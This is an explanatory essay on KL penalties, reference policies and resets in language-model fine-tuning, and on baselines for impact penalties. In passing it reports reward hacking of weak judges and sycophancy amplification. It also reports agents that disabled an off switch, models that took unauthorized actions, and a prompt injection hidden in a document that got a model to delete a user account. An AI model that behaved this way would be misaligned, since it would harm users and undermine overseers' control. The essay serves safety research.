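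Fine-tuning without a penalty changed the scores by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and improvements were about as common as declines. In a test on two of the models, raising the weight of a KL penalty from 0 to 0.5 reduced the average change from 4.7 to 2.3 points. Scores generally moved back towards the original model's whether fine-tuning had made them worse or better. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers changed the scores by only 1.5 points on average. Elcock and colleagues conclude that these models largely inherited the alignment of the model they started from, and that training made it neither much worse nor much better.

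The trained policy would inherit the reference policy's biases even if the reward were perfect. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives this from the tilting formula. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the reward model captures this exactly. At β = 1, tilting multiplies the reference policy's odds of giving A rather than B by 60/40, or 1.5. If the reference policy gives the two answers equally often, the trained policy gives A 60 per cent of the time. If the reference policy gives A only 10 per cent of the time, the trained policy gives it 14 per cent of the time.

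| How often the reference gives A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 87% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 95% | 99.8% |

Reducing the KL penalty weakens the reference policy's influence but exaggerates the majority's. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, calculate that when the penalty's coefficient, β, is 0.1, an answer preferred by an 80 per cent majority makes up 99.9999 per cent of the output, even if the reference policy favours neither side. They attribute this to the KL penalty, although with no penalty the majority's answer would make up 100 per cent. Lowering β has both effects because it sets how strongly the penalty rewards variety as well as how strongly it pulls the model towards the reference policy.

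Slocum and colleagues therefore give the two parts separate weights. With a weight of 1 on variety and 0.1 on closeness to the reference policy, the model in the table's first row would give A 55 per cent of the time, fairly close to the 60 per cent of people who prefer it. They tested this by training Mistral-7B on human preferences and having it write a hundred short stories about a doctor and a relative. After standard training, the model kept using the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship. Training with separate weights made the stories more varied with little loss of quality.

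Xiao and colleagues looked for the reference policy's influence in two models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They generated pairs of responses to the same prompt and compared how strongly the reference policy and the reward model favoured one over the other. The reward model's preferences were often moderate, but the reference policy usually gave one response a far higher probability. Not all of this imbalance is bias in the everyday sense, because a longer response has a lower probability due to containing more tokens. The team thinks differences in length may explain much of the imbalance.

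They first removed the reference policy and rewarded variety alone, but OPT-1.3B then wrote text that hardly resembled language. Their working version rewards variety among responses that are reasonably probable under the reference policy and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. Although this method was designed to escape the reference policy's preferences, it still relies on that policy to define normal text. It reduced the divergence between the trained models' preferences and the reward model's by 29 per cent for Llama and 41 per cent for OPT.

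The reference policy also affects how far training can amplify a fault in the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Let a be the fraction of the reference policy's answers that agree, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(r/β) over the agreeing and the correcting answers. With the best policy under a KL penalty, the fraction that agree changes by

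a(1 − a)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Suppose the reference policy agrees with false beliefs 20 per cent of the time, m₁ is 3 and m₀ is 2. Then Z is 2.2, and sycophancy rises by 7 points to 27 per cent. If it almost never agrees with them, a(1 − a) is close to zero and the same flaw in the reward does little harm, provided β is not too small. Because exp(r/β) weights the highest scores so heavily, a few agreeing answers with extreme rewards can make sycophancy rise even when correcting answers score better on average.

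To test this, Shapira and colleagues measured the difference in reward between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user, across a range of models and datasets. Rewards often favoured agreement, and the difference predicted whether training would make a model more or less sycophantic. Their remedy subtracts just enough reward from agreeing answers to stop sycophancy from rising above its level in the reference policy, but does not aim to reduce it further.

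*BA-DPO* (2026) has the same limit with biases that human raters share, such as a preference for a response feature unrelated to quality. The method removes this bias from the training signal, and the trained model then shows the feature as often as the reference policy did. Developers who want a different rate have to specify it.

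## What happens when the reference policy is moved or the penalty dropped?

If developers keep moving the reference policy, the penalty slows a model's departure from its original behaviour but no longer limits how far the model can go. If they drop the penalty, only the training algorithm's limit on each update remains. Developers have done both, mostly when training models to reason, because a penalty for unfamiliar answers can hold back the learning they want.

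### Reasoning models with and without the penalty

Reasoning training often uses rewards computed by a program that compares an answer with the known solution or runs the model's code against tests. Developers have less reason to distrust such a reward than a model of human preferences, which weakens the main argument for the KL penalty. Many teams use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The original version includes a KL penalty.

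Published reports from 2025 and 2026 differ on whether to keep the KL penalty. The Allen Institute for AI changed its practice within a year. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports a penalty coefficient, β, of 0.07 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.1 for a 13-billion-parameter model. *Olmo 3* (2025) drops the penalty "as a common practice" and reports no resulting overoptimization or instability. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of reasoning projects, lists DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo among those that left it out, but Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept it and also improved substantially. Ackermann and colleagues note that, among larger models, GLM-4.5 dropped the penalty and Kimi K2 kept it.

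Reasons for keeping or dropping the penalty also vary. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength depends on the subject, and that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) reports removing it because the team's two GPUs did not have enough memory for both the policy and a reference model. *LORE* (2025), which describes a model for judging search results, argues that supervised training had already taught the model how to reason and format its answers, so a penalty would only limit exploration. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), from NVIDIA, takes the opposite view, that dropping the penalty suits raw pretrained models but a model that can already reason coherently is worth staying close to.

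The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model with β at 0.001, then continuing from that point with and without the penalty. With the penalty, the divergence from the original model fell rapidly towards zero, so the second stage was undoing the first stage's training, and scores on a mathematics competition stopped improving. The Skywork team trained its final models without a penalty.

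Part of that pull may have come from how the team estimated the divergence. For each sampled token, the Skywork and NVIDIA teams both calculated π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the current policy gives it 0.001, the result is 493, although the log ratio is only about 6. The estimate is correct on average over many samples, but its gradient is wrong when developers use the formula directly as a training loss. *DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects the gradient and reports steadier training.

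### Does the reference cap what training can find?

With a right-or-wrong reward, exponential tilting multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem 10 per cent of the time, and does so by an unusual method once in 10,000 tries. Even if the ideal policy is right every time, each correct answer is only ten times as likely as before, so the unusual method appears once in 1,000 tries. Lowering β further doesn't change this. Dymetman saw keeping the correct answers in their original proportions as an advantage because it preserved variety, but it is a drawback for developers who want a model to discover new methods.

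Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, attribute a common pattern in reasoning models to the penalty. After reinforcement learning, a model usually solves more problems on its first try, but with hundreds of tries the original model often solves as many or more. They replaced the usual KL divergence with one that takes the reference as its first argument, so that the penalty no longer rules out answers the reference never gives. They also flattened the reference distribution where rewards were low.

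They tested this on problems from two mathematics competitions that a 7-billion-parameter model had never solved in 1,024 tries. After training with the ordinary penalty, the model solved 25 per cent of these problems from the first competition and 17 per cent from the second, again with 1,024 tries. With the new method, it solved 35 and 48 per cent. Each group had only around ten problems, and the algorithm also reset the reference during training, so the direction of the penalty may not explain the whole gain. The model trained with the ordinary penalty also solved some problems that the original had not, so that penalty did not impose an absolute cap.

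A fixed reference can hold back learning even when the required change is small. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) taught a small language model to add numbers of up to seven digits, then used reinforcement learning to extend it to eight. Most failures came from a few tokens where the model treated a number as one digit shorter. Under the ordinary penalty, the probability of the right token often rose and then fell back to its original level. When they reduced the penalty wherever the original model was uncertain, the model learned much better. This would help less with the redefined arithmetic symbols in the previous section, because the original model was confident about their usual meanings.

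*CARE-RFT* (2026) finds a similar trade-off in larger reasoning models. Removing the penalty led to greater gains in mathematics, but keeping it preserved factual accuracy and the match between the model's confidence and its correctness.

A right-or-wrong reward alone doesn't favour unusual solutions, which weakens the argument that the reference is the main limit. In *SAGE*, Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026) compared several penalties on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved across three benchmarks.

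| Training | One try | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.7 | 70.8 |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 26.6 | 71.4 |
| No KL penalty | 25.8 | 70.1 |
| KL with the reference first | 26.5 | 72.7 |
| Reshaped reference | 28.4 | 72.9 |

Removing the penalty raised the reward during training but lowered both test scores. The differences are small, and results on the hardest benchmark varied by several points between runs, but they don't suggest that the penalty was keeping the model from finding solutions. The last row shows the team's own method, which raises the reference's probabilities where the model is unsure how to continue. Proof by contradiction, which was rare before, became about four times as common in the model's correct solutions.

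Sampling may therefore be the tighter limit, since training can't reinforce a solution it never samples. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports 910 small training runs under thirteen settings, one of which set β to 1, far above the usual values for reasoning. In every setting, the number of successful groups of attempts predicted the results better than the number of problems or the total number of attempts. This relationship was steeper under the strong penalty, but it still held. But the fitted curve failed to predict results for new model sizes, so it may not apply to large models.

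### What the penalty still protects

Even with a reliable checker, a model can settle on a few answers too early. GRPO learns from differences in score within a group of answers, so it learns nothing when every answer gets the same score. Researchers track this loss of variety through entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. The NVIDIA team found that a penalty with β at 0.0001 slowed the fall in entropy and made training more stable. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found that a penalty with β at 0.005 slowed both the loss of entropy and the growth of unjustified certainty in models rewarded for their own certainty, at sizes of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

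The penalty matters more when the reward is easier to exploit. Ackermann and colleagues also ran their school-mathematics experiments with a larger model and with an exact checker in place of the language-model judge. The table shows the percentage of test problems the trained models actually solved.

| Method | Checker, 0.5B model | Checker, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
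| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the exact checker, the KL penalty reduced the smaller model's accuracy by eight points, but with the judge, it prevented an almost complete collapse of the larger model. The team did not tune the penalty for these experiments. They also ran the larger model only once in each setting, but a difference of more than 50 points is unlikely to be chance.

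A KL penalty does not always prevent reward hacking when the judge is weak. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model with a judge that scored answers without reasoning first. The researchers tried four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.1, as well as no penalty. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking in every run.

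Training can be stable without keeping the model close to the original. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained small models from scratch, so there was no earlier model to preserve. It penalized divergence from the recent snapshot that had produced the training data. Without this penalty, GRPO's errors increased during training when the reward came only at the end of a task. A moving reference can therefore prevent sudden collapse, as a trust region does, while still letting the model change over time.

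### Eight runs with a moving reference

The NVIDIA team used reference resets to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following for about 16,000 GPU hours. As training went on, the KL term increasingly dominated the loss and the policy changed less and less. So whenever validation scores dropped or stopped improving, the team replaced the reference with a more recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimizer's memory of earlier updates.

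At the end of the first run, scores on competitive programming fell sharply. After a reset with the same data and settings, validation scores started rising again. The third run ended with the model repeating its answers and failing to stop, so the team added a penalty for unfinished responses. Later runs used more samples for each question and then a longer context. Over all eight runs, average scores improved by 14.7 per cent in mathematics, 13.9 per cent in programming and 54.8 per cent on logic puzzles.

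These gains can't be attributed to resetting the reference alone, because the team didn't test it without also clearing the optimizer's memory, and several runs introduced other changes. Part of the improvement on logic puzzles came from correcting the answer format, since the original model failed even easy puzzles by putting its answers in the wrong kind of brackets.

### The reset identity

Resets have a simple effect if each round of training reaches its optimum. Let π₁ be the original policy. The first round multiplies its probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales them. If the result becomes the new reference, the second round multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After k rounds the policy is

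π(y|x) = π₁(y|x) exp( k r(x, y)/β ) / Z_k(x),

where Z_k(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A single round from the original policy with a penalty strength of β/k gives exactly the same result. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) and Ackermann and colleagues both derive this identity, which also explains why updating the default in the coin example had the same effect as reducing the KL penalty.

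In the earlier example with three possible responses, one round at β = 1 raised the probability of the rare response C from 0.1 to 11 per cent. A second round with the same reference would leave it at 11 per cent. If the reference is first reset to the current policy, a second round at β = 1 raises it to 93 per cent, the same as one round at β = 0.5 from the original reference. A third round, after another reset, raises it to 99.9 per cent.

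A developer who tracks only the divergence from the latest reference will also underestimate the total change in the policy. The first round moves the policy 0.49 nats from its reference, and the second moves it 1.80 nats from the new one. These add up to 2.29 nats, but the final policy is 6.21 nats from the original reference.

In practice, each round of training stops short of its optimum. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the analysis to such rounds by comparing training with picking the best of K answers from the original model. For rewards between 0 and 1, the original reference can contribute a shortfall of up to (β log K)/T after T rounds. With β at 0.1 and K at 1,000, this limit falls from 0.69 after one round to 0.07 after ten. Training errors add to the shortfall, and the guarantee applies to a policy chosen at random from the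 T rounds, which may be better or worse than the last one.

### Why resets can beat a lower penalty

If the identity fully described real training, developers could skip the resets and choose a smaller β. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained each policy on one reward model and used a larger one to represent the true reward. The table shows how often the larger model scored the policy's summary higher than a reference summary.

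| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped three of the four models considerably. For the smaller Pythia model, the team tried six fixed penalty strengths (β) from 0.03 to 0.08, and none did as well as resets. They also compared a fixed β of 0.06 with a β of 0.3 and resets every 200 steps. By step 1,200, about where the identity predicts a match, the two policies scored similarly on the training reward, but the one with resets scored much higher on the true reward.

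Lowering β in stages while keeping the original reference gave better results than a constant β but worse results than resetting the reference. In theory, this schedule has the same optimum as the resets in every round, so the resets' advantage must come from the path that training takes.

The team proposes that longer rounds lead the policy to regions where the reward model is more accurate. Just after each reset, the reward rose quickly and the gradients became steep. Once the reward levelled off, the gradients shrank with further training, as did the reward model's errors on the policy's own summaries. The next round's penalty then kept the policy near that more reliable region, which a smaller penalty towards the original model doesn't do.

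Resets made little difference to DPO, which has no separate reward model with narrow peaks to exploit. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The advantage of resets also largely disappeared on a dataset of general instructions, where they did slightly better than an ordinary penalty for the smallest of three models and worse for the other two.

The same reasoning applies to the NVIDIA runs. If a correct answer is worth 1 and β is 0.0001, making a one-in-a-million response certain incurs a penalty of only about 0.0014. The comparison is rough because GRPO rescales its rewards, but the ideal policy is already almost always right. Halving β would hardly change that policy, and by the identity, a reset would hardly change it either. Any benefit from those resets probably came from restarting stalled training.

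### How much of the original remains

Developers can also use two references at once. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, penalize divergence from both the original policy π₀ and the current policy π_t, with weights α and 1 − α. They prove that this is equivalent to a single penalty towards a reference proportional to

π₀^α π_t^(1−α).

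In helpfulness tests, 80.9 per cent of the time a language-model judge preferred the responses of a model trained with standard PPO to those of the original model. With two reference policies, the figure was 88.4 per cent, or 90.4 per cent when the team also kept PPO's usual limit on each update.

This mixture always includes the original policy. If every round reaches its optimum, repeated rounds approach the policy that a single round would produce with a fixed reference and a penalty strength of αβ. The table applies this to response C at β = 1.

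| Reference | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 11% | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Equal mixture of original and latest | 11% | 57% | 81% | 93% |
| Latest policy | 11% | 93% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |

Equal weights halve the effective penalty, while resets keep reducing it towards zero. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) mentions another option, which is to use a moving average of the policy's parameters as the reference. Each update reduces the weight of the original parameters in the average, so in the long run this works like a reset with a delay.

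*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps a fixed reference but compares the model with it only on correct answers. If a model goes from being right 10 per cent of the time to always being right, and its correct answers keep their relative proportions, the penalty is zero. The usual penalty for the same improvement would be 2.3 nats. This method preserves a variety of solutions without discouraging accuracy, but which behaviour it preserves depends on the checker.

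*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses the original model to edit each answer from the model being trained. The original model corrects obvious faults and leaves the rest unchanged, and the model being trained then learns to produce the edited version. In tests on dialogue and programming, training plateaued early with a fixed KL penalty and eventually collapsed with no constraint. With the edits, rewards kept rising, and so did the divergence from the original model.

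The editor keeps answers coherent but offers little protection against a faulty reward. The method keeps only edits that raise the reward, so if the trained model exploits the reward and the editor removes the exploit, the method will usually reject the correction because it lowers the score.

Resetting the reference to the current policy can make a learned fault harder to remove. If the policy has begun to exploit a judge, the new reference includes that exploit, and the KL penalty now applies to returning to the earlier behaviour.

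Resets also weaken the protection against rare harms that a KL penalty gives when the reward is bounded, because each reset acts like a lower β. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million harm, one reset and a second round at β = 0.1 would remove that protection.

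## What would make one default safer than another?

Developers are choosing a default whether they keep a reference policy or replace it. A default is safe for a particular system only if following it leads to acceptable results in the states that system will reach, which may not be states in which anyone has tested the default.

Suppose a default makes a harmful mistake once in 1,000 steps in familiar situations and once in 10 steps in unfamiliar ones. Before further training, it spends 1 per cent of its steps in unfamiliar situations, so testers see about 2 mistakes in 1,000 steps. Training then produces a policy that copies the default in almost every situation, but its few different choices lead it to spend half its steps in unfamiliar ones. The trained policy makes about 50 mistakes in 1,000 steps, 25 times the rate the testers saw.

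### A world that people look after

Doing nothing works well as a default when other people or processes keep things going. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) draw the line between helpful and harmful performance at the world in which nobody deploys an agent. They expect that world to suit people fairly well because people have already improved it and will keep improving it. Human preferences also evolved to fit conditions on Earth, such as the oxygen in the air.

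They contrast this with a world whose states have nothing to do with what people want. In the game Minecraft, filling every block at random would almost never produce a player's buildings and parks. In a simpler example, the world is a position on a 48-by-48 grid, with one square that is best for people and another that is worst. The world starts fairly near the best square, and people keep moving it closer. The total value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good start and 3.7 from later human effort. A path unrelated to human preferences has an expected value of zero. Marklund and colleagues measure how severe a catastrophe is by how much of the difference between these two values an agent destroys, so an agent that reduced the value to 3.9 would have destroyed half of it.

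Nearly half of the default's value in this example depends on people continuing to act. The world without the agent is a worse standard if people have come to rely on the agent, or if nobody else does its job, as with Todorov's deteriorating machine.

Stopping halfway can also be worse than never starting. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tests a prompt that tells an agent to quit if it cannot rule out bad consequences for any action it might take next. Quitting is sensible for an agent that has only read some files, but if the agent has taken money out of one account and not yet paid it into another, quitting leaves the customer without the money.

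### Three baselines for impact penalties

Researchers who designed impact penalties had to make the same choice of default. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Victoria Krakovna and four co-workers at DeepMind write the agent's total reward as

r − β d(s, s′),

where r is the task reward, s is the actual state of the world, s′ is the baseline state and d measures how far apart they are. One of their measures, relative reachability, is the average amount by which the agent has made other states harder to reach.

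If s′ is the starting state, the agent may interfere with changes it didn't cause. The DeepMind team built a small simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and can get there just as quickly without touching the sushi. But once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. With relative reachability and this baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt. With either of the team's inaction baselines, it left the sushi alone.

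The inaction baseline compares the world with what it would have been without the agent. It is the one baseline that can make it worthwhile to put a rescued vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting. In the DeepMind test, the rescue earns 50 points and an episode lasts 20 steps. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each step the vase is intact. An agent that lifts the vase off at step 3 and leaves it there loses about 17 points by the end of the episode. An agent that puts it back two steps later loses only about 2 and keeps the 50 points.

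The stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, removes the reason for offsetting but fails when doing nothing is dangerous. If an agent driving on a winding road lets go of the wheel, the car will crash, so the baseline at every moment is a crash. The agent therefore gets no penalty for letting go, or for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. The DeepMind team suggests that following the road would be a better default for a car, but notes that such a default is hard to define for every task.

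Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, point out that each baseline contains an assumption about what keeps the world in good order.

| Baseline | What it assumes | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world was already well arranged when the agent started | The agent takes the sushi away from the customer |
| Inaction | Without the agent, other processes will arrange the world well | The agent puts the vase back on the belt |
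| Stepwise inaction | Other processes will keep adjusting well to whatever the agent has done | The agent lets go of the wheel |

A harder case appears in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), a post that Krakovna wrote under a forum name. An agent accelerates a car towards its destination, and further along the road a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. If the agent then does nothing, the car will keep moving and hit the pedestrian.

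Suppose the penalty for harm is 100 and applies to changes in either direction. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs 100 when it accelerates, because that puts it on course for a collision. Driving through the red light then adds nothing, since the collision is now the default outcome, while braking changes that outcome and adds another 100. The total penalty is therefore 100 for hitting the pedestrian and 200 for stopping. Under the original inaction baseline, in which the car never moved, hitting the pedestrian incurs a penalty of 100 and stopping in time avoids that penalty.

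Braking is a form of offsetting because it undoes the effect of accelerating. A baseline that removes every reason to offset therefore removes the good reasons too. For this reason, Vika prefers the original inaction baseline with a reward that depends on the task staying done. If the agent earned points for every step the vase stayed intact, it would no longer gain by putting the vase back.

In the comments on the post, a reader asked whether the penalty should depend on how good the baseline is. Vika replied that a baseline is meant to describe "what happens by default", so that the agent is not penalized for effects it did not cause. Turner asked how anyone would know what should happen. He also suggested training a "dumber" policy to act normally and using it as the baseline instead of doing nothing. Such a policy would probably keep steering a moving car. It would also be much like a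 language model's reference policy, so designers would have to ask how it behaves in unfamiliar situations.

### Unusual actions and changed outcomes

A KL penalty on a policy depends on how unusual its actions are, while an impact penalty depends on how much outcomes change. When small changes accumulate, the KL penalty can be small even though the impact penalty is large. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a simulated insulin controller with a reward that put too much weight on reducing the cost of insulin. One policy gave doses only slightly smaller than usual, so its actions stayed close to the default's, but the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

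The table compares a KL penalty on actions with a KL penalty on occupancy, which covers both the states a policy reaches and the actions it takes there. The scores measure the designers' true objective, and closer to zero is better. The glucose and traffic scores are in thousands.

| Training | Glucose control | Pandemic policy | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default policy | −72.6 | −12.3 | −2.3 |
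| No penalty | −599.0 | −29.6 | −57.4 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | −12.2 | −1.3 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −48.9 | −11.7 | −1.3 |
| Trained on the true objective | −43.4 | −2.7 | −0.9 |

The team compared the methods at the best penalty strength it found for each. In the glucose and pandemic simulations, the action penalty prevented disaster but left the policy no better than the default. In the traffic simulation, it worked about as well as the occupancy penalty. Without a penalty, the cars had learned to block the ramps onto a highway, which let highway traffic speed up while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp for long, so penalizing unusual actions was enough to prevent this.

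For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two penalties are equivalent, because the answer is both the action and the final state. They differ once a model uses tools. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, describe a request, hidden in a document, to demonstrate an account-deletion feature by deleting user 7731. An administrator might routinely type the same command. It does harm here because the user never gave the agent permission to delete that account, which isn't evident from the command's text. Li and Zhao conclude that a separate program should check each action against the permissions the user has granted. Such a check doesn't depend on how common the action is.

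An unusual action can also be the one that prevents harm. Suppose a reference policy presses an emergency stop once in 10,000 steps, whether or not there is an emergency. Carrying on into an accident adds nothing to the KL penalty, but at β = 0.1, the best policy will press the stop half the time in an emergency only if the reward for stopping is 0.92 points higher than the reward for carrying on.

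A penalty for changed outcomes has the corresponding fault, because it can discourage improvements. If the usual insulin doses left a patient's glucose too high, a controller that brought it down to a healthy level would incur the penalty. Measuring outcomes is also harder than measuring actions. Laidlaw and colleagues could not calculate the difference in occupancy directly, so they trained a second network to estimate it.

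### Seven defaults compared

Both kinds of penalty rely on the default behaving acceptably in any state the system reaches. The table shows what would happen if each of the usual defaults took over in such a state.

| Default | If it takes over | When this is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | Other people and processes decide what happens | Something already in motion needs attention |
| Uncontrolled physics | The system moves as its own forces dictate | The system is unstable or wearing out |
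| Uniform policy | Every available action is equally likely | Some of the actions do damage |
| Web-text prediction | The text continues in the same manner | The text so far is already harmful |
| Supervised assistant | The model follows habits learned from good examples | The examples did not cover the task |
| Human demonstrators | People use their judgement, and can stop or ask | The system has more speed or access than they had |
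| Previous checkpoint | The model does what it learned earlier | Earlier training left a fault that nobody has found |

Uncontrolled physics has an advantage over any learned default because the same laws apply in states nobody has visited. An engineer can often calculate where a falling rocket will land, but it is much harder to predict what a neural network will do in a new situation. Predictability doesn't make a default safe, however, since even a perfectly predictable trajectory can end in a crash.

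A uniform policy is the riskiest default for a system with powerful actions. If an agent has ten commands and one of them deletes a file, choosing at random for 20 steps gives an 88 per cent chance of deleting something. A penalty for leaving this default offers little protection either, since always choosing the delete command adds only 2.3 nats per step to the KL divergence.

A model that predicts web text tends to continue the pattern of the text so far. In the silent-teacher experiment, once the teacher had stopped replying, the default predicted more silence. A policy therefore incurs the KL penalty only for entering a bad situation, and the default then helps keep it there. A safer default would tend to return to normal conversation.

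Supervised training on good responses helps with this, but only for the kinds of situation the examples cover. Even finished assistants, which have had much more training than a typical reference policy, make mistakes when they act. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2 per cent of runs, the model took an action the user had not authorized, such as contacting the wrong person. This happened in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal, so checking only whether the task succeeded would have missed those cases. The rate was 38.8 per cent when the request was ambiguous, against an average of 8.4 per cent for the other kinds of task. If one of these models became the reference policy, a policy with zero divergence from it would make the same mistakes as often.

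Human demonstrators can notice that a situation is strange and ask someone, but developers usually have only an imitation of those people. Careful people seldom make serious mistakes, so they provide few examples of recovering from them. Even a perfect imitation might not be safe if it had greater powers than the person it copied. A clerk who makes 20 decisions a day, with one serious mistake in every 10,000, will make a serious mistake about once every 500 working days. A system that copies the clerk exactly but makes a million decisions a day will make about 100 serious mistakes a day.

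A previous checkpoint may be safer or less safe than the current model, depending on the situation. Li and Zhao describe a model trained to resist malicious instructions hidden in documents. It rejected more than 90 per cent of the attacks in a standard benchmark. But it carried out the request to delete user 7731, and complied with 78 per cent of attacks of that kind, because the wording contained none of the signs it had learned to associate with danger. The model from before this training refused the request. A developer who chose a reference policy by benchmark score would have picked the trained model, which deleted the account.

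### What a good record can show

The main argument for staying close to a familiar default is that its behaviour has passed testing. If testers watch a default in 3,000 varied situations and see no harm, they can be about 95 per cent confident that it causes harm in fewer than 1 in 1,000 situations. If a new policy then makes no outcome more than ten times as likely, it causes harm in fewer than 1 in 100. As with a quantilizer, this holds even if nobody knows what the harm would be.

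The reward is also most reliable for familiar behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers choose a reward with typical behaviour in mind. When a policy behaves very differently, the original reason to trust the reward no longer applies. Cohen and colleagues give a reason to fear very high rewards in particular, citing earlier theoretical work. That work shows that a system which optimizes only some of the things people care about can do great damage to the rest, and that reward-maximizing policies tend to seek power. Staying close to a default gives up some reward to avoid such policies.

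This argument assumes that the 3,000 test situations resemble the ones the new policy will reach, and that any harm would have shown up during testing. The tests would probably miss a fault that appears once in a million cases, or damage that takes a year to appear. Finally, the penalty has to limit the kind of change that matters. A cap on how much more likely each outcome can become does this directly, but a KL penalty on actions does it only loosely.

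Critics reply that the evidence no longer applies when the situation is new or the system has gained new powers. Cohen and colleagues showed that in a new situation, an optimizer can exploit even a careful imitator's uncertainty about what the demonstrators would do. New tools can also undermine the evidence, even if the policy stays the same. A deletion command that a model writes in a chat is only text, but the same command deletes the account if the model is connected to the database. In such cases, critics say, the penalty only makes the system harder to change.

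That conclusion follows only if the default's record carries almost no information about the new situation, which is too strong an assumption for many cases. A careful driver on an unfamiliar road is still likely to do better than a random one, and an assistant that has learned to ask for confirmation before large payments may also ask before a large deletion. The objection is strongest where the new situation reverses the meaning of a familiar habit, as in the deletion attack, or where a single mistake is so harmful that "likely to do better" is not enough. Developers can find out which case applies by testing the default in the states the trained policy reaches, with the tools that policy will have, before they rely on closeness to the default.

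### Time to notice mistakes

Resistance to change can be useful even if the default is no better than the alternatives, provided someone is watching. Suppose a harmful habit becomes twice as common with each update to the model, and reviewers notice it when it reaches one answer in 100 but need two weeks to respond. With weekly updates, it will be in about 4 per cent of answers by the time they respond. With daily updates, it will be in nearly every answer after one week. A penalty for departing from a recent copy of the policy can slow change in this way, and Christiano valued the KL penalty for a similar reason.

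A delay helps most when people can still reverse the mistakes they find. Turner and colleagues treat the design of a reward as a series of rounds in which designers supply a reward, the agent acts on it and the designers correct it. If the agent breaks expensive equipment in the first round, correcting the reward does not repair the equipment. Their method therefore penalizes an action a by

Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing) |,

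where Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could go on to earn if it had some other goal i. Spilling paint on a factory floor, for instance, makes it harder to achieve any goal that needs a clean floor. In small simulated worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to discourage side effects, although none of the goals described the side effects.

The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. If an agent would be switched off if it did nothing, disabling the switch would greatly increase what it could achieve, and a penalty on losses alone would allow that. In the DeepMind team's tests with the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the off switch, while those penalized for changes in either direction did not. However, penalizing gains can also discourage useful changes.

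Asking for help is another way to gain time. The pessimistic imitator asks the demonstrator what to do in unfamiliar situations. This works for decisions that can wait, such as whether to delete an account, but not when a car is about to hit a pedestrian and the driver has to brake before anyone could answer.

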